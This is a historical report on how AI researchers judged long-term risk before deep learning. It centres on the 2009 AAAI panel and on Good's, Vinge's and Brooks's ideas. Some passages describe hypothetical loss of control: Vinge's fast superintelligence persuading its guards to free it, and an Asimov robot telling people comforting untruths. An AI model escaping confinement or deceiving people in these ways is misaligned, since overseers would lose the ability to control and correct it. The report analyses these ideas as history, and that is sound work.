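# How mainstream AI researchers assessed long-term risk before deep learning

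## AI research and its institutions before 2012

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build machines able to do what people need intelligence to do, such as reason, plan, see, speak and learn. The name dates from a 1955 proposal by four researchers for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. For about as long as the field has existed, people have worried that they might lose control of such machines and be unable to correct, stop or direct them. For decades this worry appeared mostly in fiction and occasional essays. From the 1990s to about 2012, however, a number of senior AI researchers and several professional bodies put their views on record about how likely loss of control was, how much autonomy machines should have, and whether anyone should use them to kill.

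In this report, the mainstream of the field means the officers and panels of its professional societies, academics at established laboratories, and the people who wrote its standard textbooks. Powell (2023) borrows James Fleck's term "AI establishment" for much the same group in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, a study of ten researchers and industry figures who met in Italy in 1972 to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence. The mainstream is defined here by position, not opinion, so it includes both a robotics professor who expected machines to replace humanity and a colleague who thought the idea absurd.

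Starting in the 2000s, a much smaller set of groups worked under the name artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In *The Origins of “Artificial Intelligence”*, the roboticist Brooks (2018) counted 47 papers in their journal over ten years, compared with 2,080 since 1987 in one of the half-dozen major computer vision journals. Brooks wanted journalists to understand that the AGI groups had no special claim to the goal of human-level AI, a machine that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Thousands of ordinary AI researchers had pursued that goal since the 1950s.

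The 1990s are a sensible place to start because researchers were then beginning to use agents (programs and robots that choose actions to reach given goals) outside the laboratory, on the internet and on roads. Some old questions about control then became design questions. A sensible place to stop is 2012, because the field's methods changed so much afterwards that earlier and later forecasts rest on different evidence.

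Six organisations come up repeatedly in this history:

- AAAI, the main North American society of AI researchers, dates from 1980; it was the American Association for Artificial Intelligence until 2007, became the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and convened a panel on long-term AI futures in 2008–2009.
- IJCAI, the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence, has run the field's leading international meeting since 1969.
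- AISB, the Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and Simulation of Behaviour, is the British society.
- EURON, the European Robotics Research Network, linked robotics laboratories across Europe and sponsored early work on the ethics of robots.
- The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society is the robotics branch of the IEEE, the large international association of electrical and electronics engineers.
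- ICRAC, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, is a campaigning group that four academics founded in 2009 to seek limits on armed robots.

### What the machines could do

Most AI programs of the period used some mix of a few techniques. Search programs listed the available moves, then the replies to each move, and so on, and picked the branch that scored best. In logic-based systems, people wrote facts and rules as formal sentences, and the program derived what followed from them. The "expert systems" of the 1980s applied hundreds or thousands of such rules, which engineers had gathered from human specialists. Planning programs were given a description of what each action does and searched for a sequence of actions that led from the present state to a goal. Probabilistic programs assigned a probability to each hypothesis and revised it as evidence arrived. Machine learning was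 done on a small scale. A program adjusted a modest number of parameters to fit its examples, and engineers usually decided beforehand which features of the data it would use.

In nearly all of this work, people supplied the knowledge and specified the goal. A program that excelled in its domain could be useless on problems just outside it.

The best-known case is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997 by searching some 200 million positions a second. Allen (1998), in *AI Growing Up*, noted that many AI researchers went out of their way to distance themselves from the victory, saying the program had no intelligence in it. Allen listed their usual objections, which were that the program does only one thing, that people don't work that way, and (Allen's favourite) that a program can't be intelligent if one understands how it works. Allen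 thought all of these were wrong, but also warned against overestimating such programs. People find chess hard and seeing easy, and for machines it is the other way round. Someone who pictures the machine as a person will therefore conclude that a champion chess program must be superintelligent, when it may be unable to recognise a chair.

On 8 October 2005 a Stanford University car called Stanley won a race for driverless vehicles that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, had organised in the Nevada desert. Stanley covered about 131 miles in a little under seven hours, and four of the other 22 vehicles also finished. In the first such race, a year earlier, no vehicle had got as far as eight miles. Progress was fast, but the course had no pedestrians or ordinary traffic, and the organisers gave the teams the route as a list of coordinates.

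Machine perception lagged behind other areas of AI. *AI Comes Of Age* (Anthes, January 2009) opened with a Stanford robot that, on a spoken request, rolled into the next room, found a stapler on a table and brought it back. A trade journalist could still treat this as news. IBM's Watson received the clues as text when it beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, because the contest did not require it to hear them.

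Narrow successes like these affected what researchers thought they were doing. Nilsson (1995), in *Eye on the Prize*, described a long shift from the original aim of programs with general problem-solving ability to specialised "performance programs", and predicted a swing back. A few years later John McCarthy, who had named the field, complained in *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI* that slow progress, and the demand to exploit what already worked, had led many people to redefine AI in ways that ruled out human-level AI. Allen offered roughly the sort of definition McCarthy had in mind, in which intelligence measures how well an agent performs certain tasks, so that even a thermostat can have some. On that view, the question of what happens when machines overtake people hardly comes up.

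### The AI winters

Funding had had a similar effect. An AI winter is a period when funding and interest decline after high expectations go unmet. By 1990 the field had been through one, in the 1970s, and was a few years into a second.

The first AI winter followed the optimism of the 1950s and 1960s. In 1966 an American government committee found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and the sponsors, who had spent some 20 million dollars, stopped funding it. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British research council that no part of AI had produced the impact its practitioners had promised, and the government then withdrew support from AI at most British universities. A year later DARPA cancelled a contract for speech understanding worth three million dollars a year. It had expected a system that pilots could talk to,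 but the one it received recognised words only in a particular order. Membership of the main American interest group for AI still almost tripled between 1973 and 1978, so the decline was more in funding for large laboratories than in the field itself.

Expert systems revived investment in AI. By 1985 companies were spending over a billion dollars a year on it, and Menzies (2003), in *21st-Century AI*, likened the boom to the dot-com bubble. Older researchers saw the danger of a collapse. In a discussion at AAAI's 1984 meeting, published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which the big government projects fail, the start-ups fold, and everybody hurriedly renames their research to avoid being associated with AI. He thought this unlikely. In 1987 the market for computers designed to run Lisp, the standard AI programming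 language, collapsed, and an industry worth half a billion dollars disappeared within a year. Many companies then abandoned their expert systems because they were too costly to maintain.

The 1984 discussion shows habits of mind that researchers took into the following decades. Roger Schank recalled that a colleague had told him ten years earlier that he was promising too much, and that he had answered that he could do it in ten years. He had not, and he now thought that fifty might not be enough. Schank also held that public opinion was irrelevant and that the real threat was the disappointment of big business. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon doubted that even this was a threat, because he thought buyers whose hopes proved too high would simply become better informed. Only Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science* magazine, raised the public's fears. He said that "Frankenstein" anxieties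 about losing work, privacy and control were as strong as the public's hopes, and that it was no use dismissing them as neurotic. He added that physicists worried about arms control and chemists about toxic waste, so AI researchers could reasonably take a position on what their own work might do.

Most AI researchers were slow to take up the suggestion that thinking machines might take over. That warning and the earlier promise of thinking machines within twenty years both assume fast progress, so researchers who had watched funders punish the promise had reason to avoid the warning too. They were just as tired of hearing from outsiders that AI was impossible, which made any sweeping claim about the far future unattractive. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a review by a philanthropic funder, finds that few experts after about 1973 seemed to discuss human-level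 AI even as a medium-term possibility, in part because the earlier optimism had failed. This caution largely reflects the history of funding, so it is weak evidence about how far off such machines were.

### The intelligence explosion and the singularity

Two ideas from outside this cautious consensus shaped later arguments about it. The first came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had been a codebreaker in the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would be better at it than any person. It could design a machine better than itself, which could then design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence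 explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's argument that each machine could design a better one does not establish how much better, or how long the work would take. If every generation improves on the last by the same amount or more, ability grows without limit. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, their total never exceeds twice the first. An intelligence explosion therefore depends on how large the successive improvements are, although Good regarded it as beyond question.

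Good saw both promise and danger in ultraintelligent machines. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. It also calls such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that later quotations often drop. Six years earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had written that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He said the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, but he left open how to do that.

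The second idea is the singularity. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction novelist, raised it in *Omni* magazine in 1983 and developed it ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), written for a symposium sponsored by NASA. He used the word for the moment when technology creates intelligence greater than human and the old ways of predicting the future stop working. He compared this to the rise of humankind, since no animal could have foreseen what people would do.

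Good described a specific mechanism, machines designing machines, while Vinge described a limit to prediction that several mechanisms might bring about. Vinge thought superhuman intelligence might arise in computers, in large networks together with their users, in people closely joined to computers, or in people whose brains biologists had improved. He thought amplifying human intelligence would probably be easier than building AI from scratch. Someone could therefore accept the singularity without Good's self-designing machine, or accept Good's intelligence explosion and still think that people could foresee, and partly steer, its results.

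Good and Vinge also disagreed about control. Good thought the machine might be docile, but Vinge replied that it would no more be a tool for people than people are a tool for rabbits. Vinge thought confinement would fail because a mind running a million times faster than its guards would have years, by its own clock, to come up with helpful advice that would also set it free. He thought a ban would fail too, because each step in automation brought such a large economic and military advantage that a country which forbade it would only let someone else get there first.

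Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before 2000. Vinge said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, a range he based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also said his forecast could prove wrong if single neurons turned out to compute far more than people believed, in which case hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever "wake up".

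The inventor Ray Kurzweil later took the singularity to a mass audience, and people came to conflate the two ideas. By 2010 people often used the word for Good's explosion, as the philosopher Chalmers noted in *The Singularity*. A mainstream researcher who dismissed "the singularity" might therefore have been rejecting Good's mechanism, Vinge's claim about prediction or Kurzweil's timetable, and it is not always clear which.

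### Asimov's three laws

When researchers discussed how to keep machines safe, they tended to reach for a piece of fiction. The writer Isaac Asimov had grown bored with stories in which robots destroy their creators, and in 1940, with the editor John W. Campbell, he drew up three laws that engineers in his stories build into every robot's brain. They first appeared in print in the short story "Runaround":

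1. A robot may not injure a person, or let a person come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the first law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless doing so conflicts with the first or second law.

Asimov's laws influenced the profession. Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot, traced his interest in robotics to reading Asimov as a teenager. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, tested the laws as an engineering specification, using the stories as thought experiments, and found problems with almost every word. A robot ordered to pull a bar "firmly" bends it, because it is much stronger than the person who gave the order. A mind-reading robot concludes that unwelcome truths are a form of injury, and so tells people what they want to hear. Whoever defines "human" for the robot can exclude people by skin colour or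 accent, and the first law then doesn't protect them. Almost any action carries some risk to somebody, so a robot that followed the first law literally could do very little. It therefore has to judge how much risk is acceptable, although the laws were supposed to settle that.

Asimov himself remarked that his laws were just ambiguous enough to keep supplying him with plots. Vinge's objection would apply even to well-drafted rules. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would then favour the more dangerous models. Clarke identified the problem of stating what people want precisely enough for a machine, and Vinge identified the separate problem of getting anyone to accept the loss of capability that safe rules would bring.

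### The result of 2012

The period ended with the 2012 ImageNet competition in image recognition. Each team received about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and its program then had to name the contents of new ones, with five guesses for each picture. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, a program made of layers of simple units joined by adjustable weights. Training compares the network's answer with the correct label and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The Toronto network missed on 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the next best team, which used hand-designed features.

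Little about the method was new in principle. As Brooks points out, the training procedure dates from the 1980s, when most networks had two or three layers; making it work with more layers took some changes in technique and far more computing power. The Toronto network had eight layers and about 60 million weights, and trained in under a week on two graphics cards sold for video games. Researchers named the approach deep learning, after the number of layers, and most teams had adopted it by the next year's competition.

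## The 2009 AAAI panel: loss of control is unlikely

In 2008, the president of AAAI asked a panel of well-known researchers to consider, among other things, whether people might lose control of intelligent machines. The panel's chairs wrote in August 2009 that the panel doubted this would happen on a large scale, and that researchers should explain to the public how unlikely such outcomes were. Their document is only a short interim report, but it comes closer than any other from the period to a collective view of mainstream AI researchers on this question.

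Eric Horvitz, the AAAI president and a researcher at Microsoft, convened the panel partly because of what people outside the field were saying about AI. He told The New York Times in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) that technologists had begun replacing religion in the past five to eight years, and that their ideas had something in common with the Rapture, the belief that God will carry the faithful up to heaven. He felt that AI researchers would eventually have to make some sort of statement because the enthusiasts and the worriers had become so loud.

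Horvitz also had a personal reason, which he explained in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). He had been friendly with I. J. Good and remembered him as a funny man who called many of his own ideas "partly baked". Now he saw people outside the field treating Good's 1965 paper as a Bible. He thought that even if researchers considered such scenarios crazy or improbable, it would be useful to find out whether they could do anything in advance about a bad outcome.

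Under its terms of reference, which are still on AAAI's website, the panel was to consider what AI might achieve and when, including machines that match or surpass people, and to review and respond to concerns about the loss of human control. It was also to consider steps that researchers could take early, such as guidelines for research and policies that limit the behaviour of autonomous systems. The terms mention Good's intelligence explosion, Vinge's singularity and Asimov's laws.

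The panel had 25 members, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. Five were past or current presidents of AAAI, and three more, including Selman, later held the office. The members knew very well what the machines of the day could do. Sebastian Thrun had led the team that built Stanley, Andrew Ng's group at Stanford had built the robot that fetched the stapler, and David McAllester, of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, had done work on game search that influenced Deep Blue. Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen kept a blog on machine ethics, which studies how to build machines that make moral decisions. In *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), they remarked that nobody from the machine ethics community had been at the event.

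Horvitz split the members into three groups. McAllester chaired the one on the pace of progress and concerns about control, Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California the one on disruptive advances, and David Waltz of Columbia University the one on ethics and law. Members conferred by phone and email from mid-2008, and 19 of them met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. On 15 July the chairs and six other members gave a one-hour briefing at the IJCAI conference in Pasadena. The chairs' report followed a few weeks later.

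### Findings on the long term

Horvitz and Selman (2009) began *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* by writing that the general public, science-fiction writers and futurists tend to dwell on radical outcomes and overlook the many opportunities and problems of putting AI to ordinary use. They associated utopian outcomes with Kurzweil's singularity and catastrophic ones with popular novels and films about robots that escape control.

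Members then reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion. Overall, they doubted that such an explosion or a singularity would occur, or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. Horvitz and Selman gave no probabilities or dates for these outcomes, although the terms of reference had included timing.

The panel nevertheless agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex systems would be valuable, to reduce unexpected outcomes. Verifying a program means proving from its code that it can never do certain things, whatever input it receives. Testing is weaker because it covers only the inputs someone tries. Five years later, in the memo *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) named theorem proving, decision theory and program verification as the likely tools, and said that some of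 the work the panel had reviewed amounted to modern, more formal versions of Asimov's laws.

Such proofs face the difficulty that Clarke had found in the original laws, because somebody must first state exactly what the machine may not do. A proof about a robot also needs a description of the world the robot will act in. Selman's slides *Intelligence Explosion*, from about five years after the panel, listed characterising new or unpredictable environments as a problem that verification would have to address.

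Some panelists wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a classification of the forms that accelerating machine intelligence could take. The term did need a better definition, because Good had left open how large the successive improvements would be. Horvitz and Selman expected such technical work to show how likely each form was and what risks it carried.

McAllester's group also suggested telling people and organisations outside the field that the radical outcomes were unlikely, and sharing the reasons for scientists' "overall comfort". It suggested teaching people how AI could improve their lives and turning attention back to problems researchers could act on soon.

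### The case for the panel's scepticism

Panel members gave several reasons for this conclusion in scattered parts of the report and in comments to reporters, but the report contains no step-by-step argument for it.

The panel's main reason for thinking loss of control unlikely was that progress was slow. Horvitz and Selman described AI as a field of "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" and added that its scientists openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. In *Smart machines*, *New Scientist* reporter Campbell (2009) gave a more specific version from the July briefing. Most members doubted that an intelligence explosion would come in the foreseeable future because no existing project looked likely to lead to a system that could improve itself. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University pointed out that much AI research aimed to build what he called "idiot-savants", programs that are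 good at one narrow task, rather than a general system.

Combined with what machines could do in 2009, this makes a strong case. For Good's process to start, a machine has to be skilled at AI research, which draws on nearly everything machines of the time did badly, from understanding language to noticing that an experiment has gone wrong. Programs still had trouble telling everyday objects apart. A machine that escaped control on a large scale would also have to cope with human attempts to stop it, in situations its designers had never prepared it for. Failure in unfamiliar situations was the best-known weakness of AI programs. The panel's members had watched their own systems fail in this way for decades, whereas Vinge had based his dates largely on improving hardware.

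The New Yorker's account of the meeting also set out doubts about Good's mechanism itself, in which each machine designs a better one. Nobody fully understands what intelligence is, so nobody knows whether it can keep increasing or where it would stop. Better software design might not be enough without knowledge acquired slowly through experience. A program that rewrites itself may also break itself, and as late as 2015 the magazine wrote that no programmer had ever produced code that substantially improved itself.

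The panel also thought that excitement about the far future drew attention away from problems such as privacy, criminal misuse and legal liability, which were closer, easier to define and ready to be worked on at once. Selman recalled that members felt the warnings came from outside AI and were too alarmist, and that the field called for careful study without great urgency. On this reading, the panel's advice is coherent. If disaster was improbable and distant, it made sense for researchers to do the verification work that would be useful in any case and otherwise work on nearer problems.

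### The missing rationale

The report's weakness is that Horvitz and Selman recommended sharing the rationale for scientists' comfort but did not write it out themselves. The reasons they did give support a weaker conclusion than the one they drew.

Slow progress is evidence about when very capable machines will arrive, but it has little bearing on whether people could control them afterwards. Panel members told the Pasadena audience they unanimously agreed that human-level AI, meaning a system with expertise across a range of domains, was possible in principle. Their confidence about control therefore needs either a stated time limit or a reason to think highly capable machines would stay correctable, and Horvitz and Selman gave neither.

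Whether novelists share a fear also has no bearing on whether it is true. The report's account of where the fears came from is also incomplete. Horvitz's terms of reference mentioned Good and Vinge, but the report mentions neither and instead presents Kurzweil and Asimov as the representatives of long-term thinking. It therefore omits that the idea of an intelligence explosion came from a scientific paper by Good, a friend of the panel's chair.

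The argument about neglected near-term problems is good, but it is about how researchers should spend their time. Someone could accept it completely and still think loss of control is fairly likely in the long run.

Horvitz and Selman also expressed doubt about the intelligence explosion, the singularity and large-scale loss of control in a single sentence, but nearly all their reasons apply to the first two. People could lose control without an intelligence explosion, by handing one decision after another to systems they no longer understood well enough to correct. The report mentions growing reliance on automation and the spread of sophisticated AI tools to developers outside research, but only as background. In 2014 Horvitz listed both a slow, "insidious" path to uncontrollable machines and a fast one.

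The order of the recommendations is also odd. The panel wanted to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, while some of its members wanted technical work that would help show how likely those outcomes were. An expert can reasonably hold a firm opinion before the detailed work is done, but an institution that announces such an opinion first has some obligation to do the work afterward.

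It seems that no final report ever appeared. In July 2009 The New York Times wrote that one was expected later that year, and in August the chairs wrote that it had not yet been issued. That sentence was still in the abstract when Horvitz and Selman (2012) republished their text as a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, a book edited by Amnon Eden and others. In 2026, AAAI's page on the panel offers only the chairs' report and the slides from Pasadena, and Microsoft lists the work among Horvitz's publications as an interim report. A later presidential panel, which included seven of the same people, did produce a full report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025), with a chapter on each of 17 topics and a survey of 475 respondents. The chairs' summary of the 2009 panel records no votes or minority opinions, so readers cannot tell from it how many members were sceptical, or how strongly.

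### The comparison with 1975

Asilomar was already famous for a 1975 meeting where more than 140 biologists, physicians and lawyers discussed the hazards of recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. Scientists had halted some recombinant DNA experiments beforehand, and the meeting led to guidelines for resuming them.

Horvitz and Selman wrote that they chose the site mainly because it is a fabulous place for a reflective meeting, but they welcomed the association with the biologists' meeting. Both gatherings symbolized scientists taking responsibility for the social effects of their work, and the chairs hoped to write something as crisp and readable as the biologists' report. They said the symbolism ended there, because the biologists had faced fast developments and an urgent decision in the middle of a moratorium, while AI was moving steadily and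 rather slowly. Some panelists thought that any sense of urgency about AI came from non-experts, and the chairs cited Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and the film that was about to follow it as an example.

Selman later pointed out that the 1975 experiments carried immediate risks for the researchers and the population, and that physical containment dealt with much of that risk. Nobody in 2009 could name an AI experiment that needed stopping. This difference is real, but it doesn't settle how early a field should start planning. Campbell noted that the biologists foresaw the widespread use of genetic engineering while it still had no practical applications, whereas AI was already in use in homes, cars and swimming pools. Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 meeting, told The New York Times that scientists should talk to the public before opinions become fixed, and cited the dispute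 over genetically modified food as a case of waiting too long.

The two meetings also had different outcomes. Horvitz's terms of reference had raised the possibility of guidelines for research, and in July The New York Times still reported that the panel was looking for ways to guide the research, perhaps by keeping some of it inside a high-security laboratory. The August report contains no guidelines and does not mention the laboratory.

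### Disagreement inside the panel

The chairs' phrase "overall skepticism" covers a wide range of opinion. According to Campbell, members' estimates of how long human-level AI would take ranged from 20 to 1,000 years. If the shortest estimate was right, it would arrive within the careers of many researchers then working, and they could not leave the problem of control to a later generation.

The clearest dissenter was McAllester, who had chaired the very group that studied loss of control. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow talked to him that summer and summarised his views in a blog post, *The Singularity* (2009). McAllester expected two milestones:

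1. "Operational sentience", when people can easily converse with computers. The first sign would be automated help systems that really help, and later on computers would become fun to talk to.
2. The "AI chain reaction", when a computer turns itself into a better version of itself, which then does the same again. McAllester thought machines would need this step before they could do everything people can.

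McAllester would not commit to a date for the singularity, but he told Fortnow that it could happen in the next couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually. In November 2009 he told a Pittsburgh newspaper that there was a 10% chance it would come within 25 years and a 90% chance it would come within 75, and he called it an "incredibly dangerous scenario". He later told The New Yorker that he was uncomfortable claiming 99% certainty that people were safe for fifty years, because it felt like hubris.

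McAllester's figures are no better supported than his colleagues' belief that loss of control was unlikely. In Fortnow's summary, McAllester's view depends on the premise that people are just fancy computers. That premise implies that machines could match people, but not when. Unlike the panel, though, McAllester stated his position in numbers and years, so others could see how far they disagreed with him and could eventually check his predictions. Fortnow rejected the premise because he believed that people have a self-awareness and a kind of reasoning beyond any machine. The panel could not use that objection because it had agreed that human-level AI was possible.

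McAllester, the member most worried about the long term, was also absent from the list of speakers for the July briefing, where the panel first presented its conclusions to colleagues. The programme entry, IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), lists the chairs of the other two groups, though. The omission may have an ordinary explanation, such as travel.

The press quoted one member, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, a former AAAI president, as having changed his views. He told The New York Times that he went into the February meeting very optimistic about AI and convinced that Kurzweil and Bill Joy were far off in their predictions. Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, was known for his fears about the technology. The meeting made Mitchell want to speak out more, particularly about the vast amounts of personal data that companies and others were collecting. He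 didn't say he had come to agree with Joy or Kurzweil about the long term, so his change of mind fits the panel's preference for nearer problems.

Barbara Grosz of Harvard University, a third member of the panel, reported less agreement than the chairs had described. In a talk at the IJCAI conference, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2015), she listed differences of opinion within the AI community about loss of control among the issues the panel had found the field must address. The interim report, by contrast, presents the disagreement as one between experts and outsiders.

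### Press coverage and replies

The two main articles appeared in late July, before the report, and both made the researchers look more frightened than the report does. The *New York Times* described them as "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI and as debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of control. Further down, it reported that they thought themselves a long way from HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001*, and generally discounted the idea of a centralised superintelligence. Fortnow thought the article read a bit like bad science fiction. *New Scientist* opened with an invasion of intelligent machines, but Campbell then reported the members' scepticism accurately, including Dietterich's remark that the singularity was perhaps not their biggest worry.

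Coverage could also make the panel look less ambitious than it was. The blog post *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009) concluded from the *Times* that the researchers had dealt only with near-term issues, and described the conference as not terribly interesting. Two weeks later, the blogger read the terms of reference, which included questions about surpassing human intelligence and losing control, and was impressed that the field was taking these things seriously. The report itself has only a few paragraphs on the subject, which places it somewhere between those two impressions.

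Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, objected to the advice on reassuring the public. Hibbard (2010), in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, expected machines much more intelligent than people within the lifetimes of children already born. He counted the panel among the "calming voices", along with Kurzweil, whom the panel had used as its example of a radical. He granted that people might keep control of the machines, but asked which people would have it. He argued that obedient machines could still put millions out of work and give a dictator an unbeatable army, and that reassurance about control does not address those dangers.

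The 2012 book printed two replies after the chairs' text. In the first, Itamar Arel, an engineer who worked on machine learning, argued that the report reflected the field's disappointment. Researchers had waited so long for a breakthrough that they now thought of AI only in its current narrow form, so he considered their scepticism little guide to what would follow if a breakthrough came. He thought one might well come fairly soon, probably with inspiration from neuroscience, and gave "deep machine learning" as an example of what that inspiration had already produced. He wanted researchers to assume that human-level machines were plausible and to ask how long people would be able to steer them, how to keep them from hostile users, and whether people could prevent a serious conflict of interests from ending in catastrophe. He warned that simply dismissing such scenarios might prove a historic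 mistake.

Arel's point about narrowness is the best criticism of the panel from the time because it addresses the evidence behind the panel's view. The members' extensive experience was all with systems of one general kind, so it could not show how a different kind would behave.

Vinge wrote the second reply, which was much gentler than the first. He agreed with the panel that AI research was only one part of a much larger human undertaking and that better collaboration between people and machines was important. He thought this collaboration and continued discussion were the most important measures for a good outcome. He added that nobody needed to be a lone voice warning about the singularity, the way they might about climate change, because more and more people would become involved in it over time, mostly for happy reasons.

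## The view that human-level machines were distant or would arrive gradually

The AAAI panel did not write down most of its reasons, but other sceptics argued at more length. In June 2008 the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the singularity. The editor's introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, made fun of people who hoped to upload their minds to a computer before they died, but most of the contributors the magazine invited had not publicly taken a side.

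The sceptics in that report, and in the debate around it, made three arguments that are easy to confuse, though any one could be true even if the other two were false. Some said that human intelligence is too complex to reproduce soon. Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist, said that machines would improve gradually and that people would change along with them. Others said that growth in intelligence has to level off.

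### Intelligence is too complex to reproduce soon

For its report, *Spectrum* also asked well-known scientists and technologists for short statements. Douglas Hofstadter of Indiana University, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, doubted that a singularity would come in the next couple of centuries, because he thought life and intelligence were far more complex than its proponents seemed to believe. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, thought it unlikely, at least for a long time. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker saw no reason at all to expect one.

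Hofstadter was the only AI researcher of the three, and built programs that modelled mental processes such as seeing analogies. Moore made computer chips and Pinker studied language and the mind. That doesn't disqualify them, but their arguments were thin. Moore admitted that he did not know why he felt as he did, and offered only one reason, that people also have hands and bodies, which machines would struggle to match even if they became intellectually more capable than people. This concedes most of what Good needed, since designing machines is largely intellectual work. Pinker listed domed cities, jet-packs and nuclear-powered cars, which futurists had promised in his childhood but never came. His examples are a fair warning that a vivid picture of the future is not evidence for it, but they don't show whether this future is twenty years away or two hundred.

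A better case comes from brain research. In the same report, the science writer John Horgan examined a calculation that many enthusiasts relied on. If a brain has a quadrillion connections and each handles ten signals a second, it performs ten quadrillion operations a second, which supercomputers would surpass within a decade. But the neuroscientists Horgan consulted did not know how the signals carry information, and some thought the brain used several codes at once. Steven Rose of the Open University suspected that computation also happens inside cells and through hormones, in which case the total could be many orders of magnitude higher. On this view, the calculation gives at best a minimum for the hardware and does not show what program to run.

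Brooks (2017) later illustrated the same gap with a worm. Biologists had known the full wiring of its 302 neurons and their 7,000 connections for about thirty years, and hundreds of people had studied it. But members of a project to simulate the worm from the bottom up said they were not yet halfway there.

All this is strong evidence against dates extrapolated from hardware trends, but much weaker evidence for Hofstadter's "couple of centuries". If nobody knows how the brain produces intelligence, nobody knows how much work remains. The argument also holds only if engineers must understand the brain before they can match it. Chalmers pointed out in *The Singularity* that evolution had produced human intelligence without understanding anything.

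Vinge made a related reply in the *Spectrum* report, where he stood by 2030 as the latest likely date. He granted that if Brooks was right that computation was the wrong way to think about what brains do, the mistake could be a "showstopper" for AI. But AI was only one of the routes he had named in 1993, and he had since added another, tiny networked processors embedded everywhere. Speaking to AI researchers two years later in *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) counted hundreds of thousands of serious researchers working on these routes, many of them unaware that they were part of any such enterprise.

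Having several routes to the singularity makes it more likely only if no single obstacle blocks them all. Some of Vinge's routes also make it more likely by loosening the criteria for what counts as a singularity. He conceded in 2008 that if humanity and its networks together became the superhuman being, people might still be arguing about whether anything had happened.

Kurzweil tried to set an upper limit on the brain's complexity. According to The NESS (2010), a sceptics' blog, he calculated that the human genome holds only about 50 million bytes once its many repetitions are compressed, and inferred that the brain's design could not be too complicated to manage. The figure limits the length of the genetic instructions, but it is a poor guide to how hard the resulting brain is to understand, because a very short program can behave in ways that nobody can predict without running it.

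### A period, not an event

Brooks was not a sceptic about human-level AI itself. He disagreed with the enthusiasts about how it would come, and with the worriers about what would follow. He put forward part of the argument in Brooks (2000), in *People are Morphing into Machines*, returned to it at a conference on the singularity in 2007, and gave the fullest version in his 2008 *Spectrum* essay. It runs roughly as follows:

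1. People are machines made of biomolecules, so engineers can in principle build other machines with human-level intelligence.
2. No single invention will bring such a machine to life. Each generation will be somewhat more intelligent than the last, under the usual economic and social pressures, so the singularity will be "a period, not an event".
3. During that period people will build more and more technology into their own bodies.
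4. They will adopt the same technologies that go into the robots, and so will always be a step ahead of them.
5. People therefore need not fear that machines will take over.

Brooks had evidence for the early steps. By 2000, thousands of people had cochlear implants, which connect electronics directly to nerves and restore hearing, and surgeons had begun testing retinal chips. He described a colleague who was "all human" from the knees up and a prototype robot from the knees down. He expected that schools would soon have to ban children from switching on internet implants during college entrance tests, and that not long afterwards a child would have little chance without one.

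In *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007*, Corwin (2007) reported that Brooks thought a powerful AI was about as likely to emerge by accident as someone was to accidentally build a Boeing 747 in their back yard. Brooks also said that the Parisians who watched the first hot-air balloons in the eighteenth century could not have worked out the problems of aircraft noise, and that people who imagined an advanced AI in the familiar world of 2007 were making the same kind of mistake.

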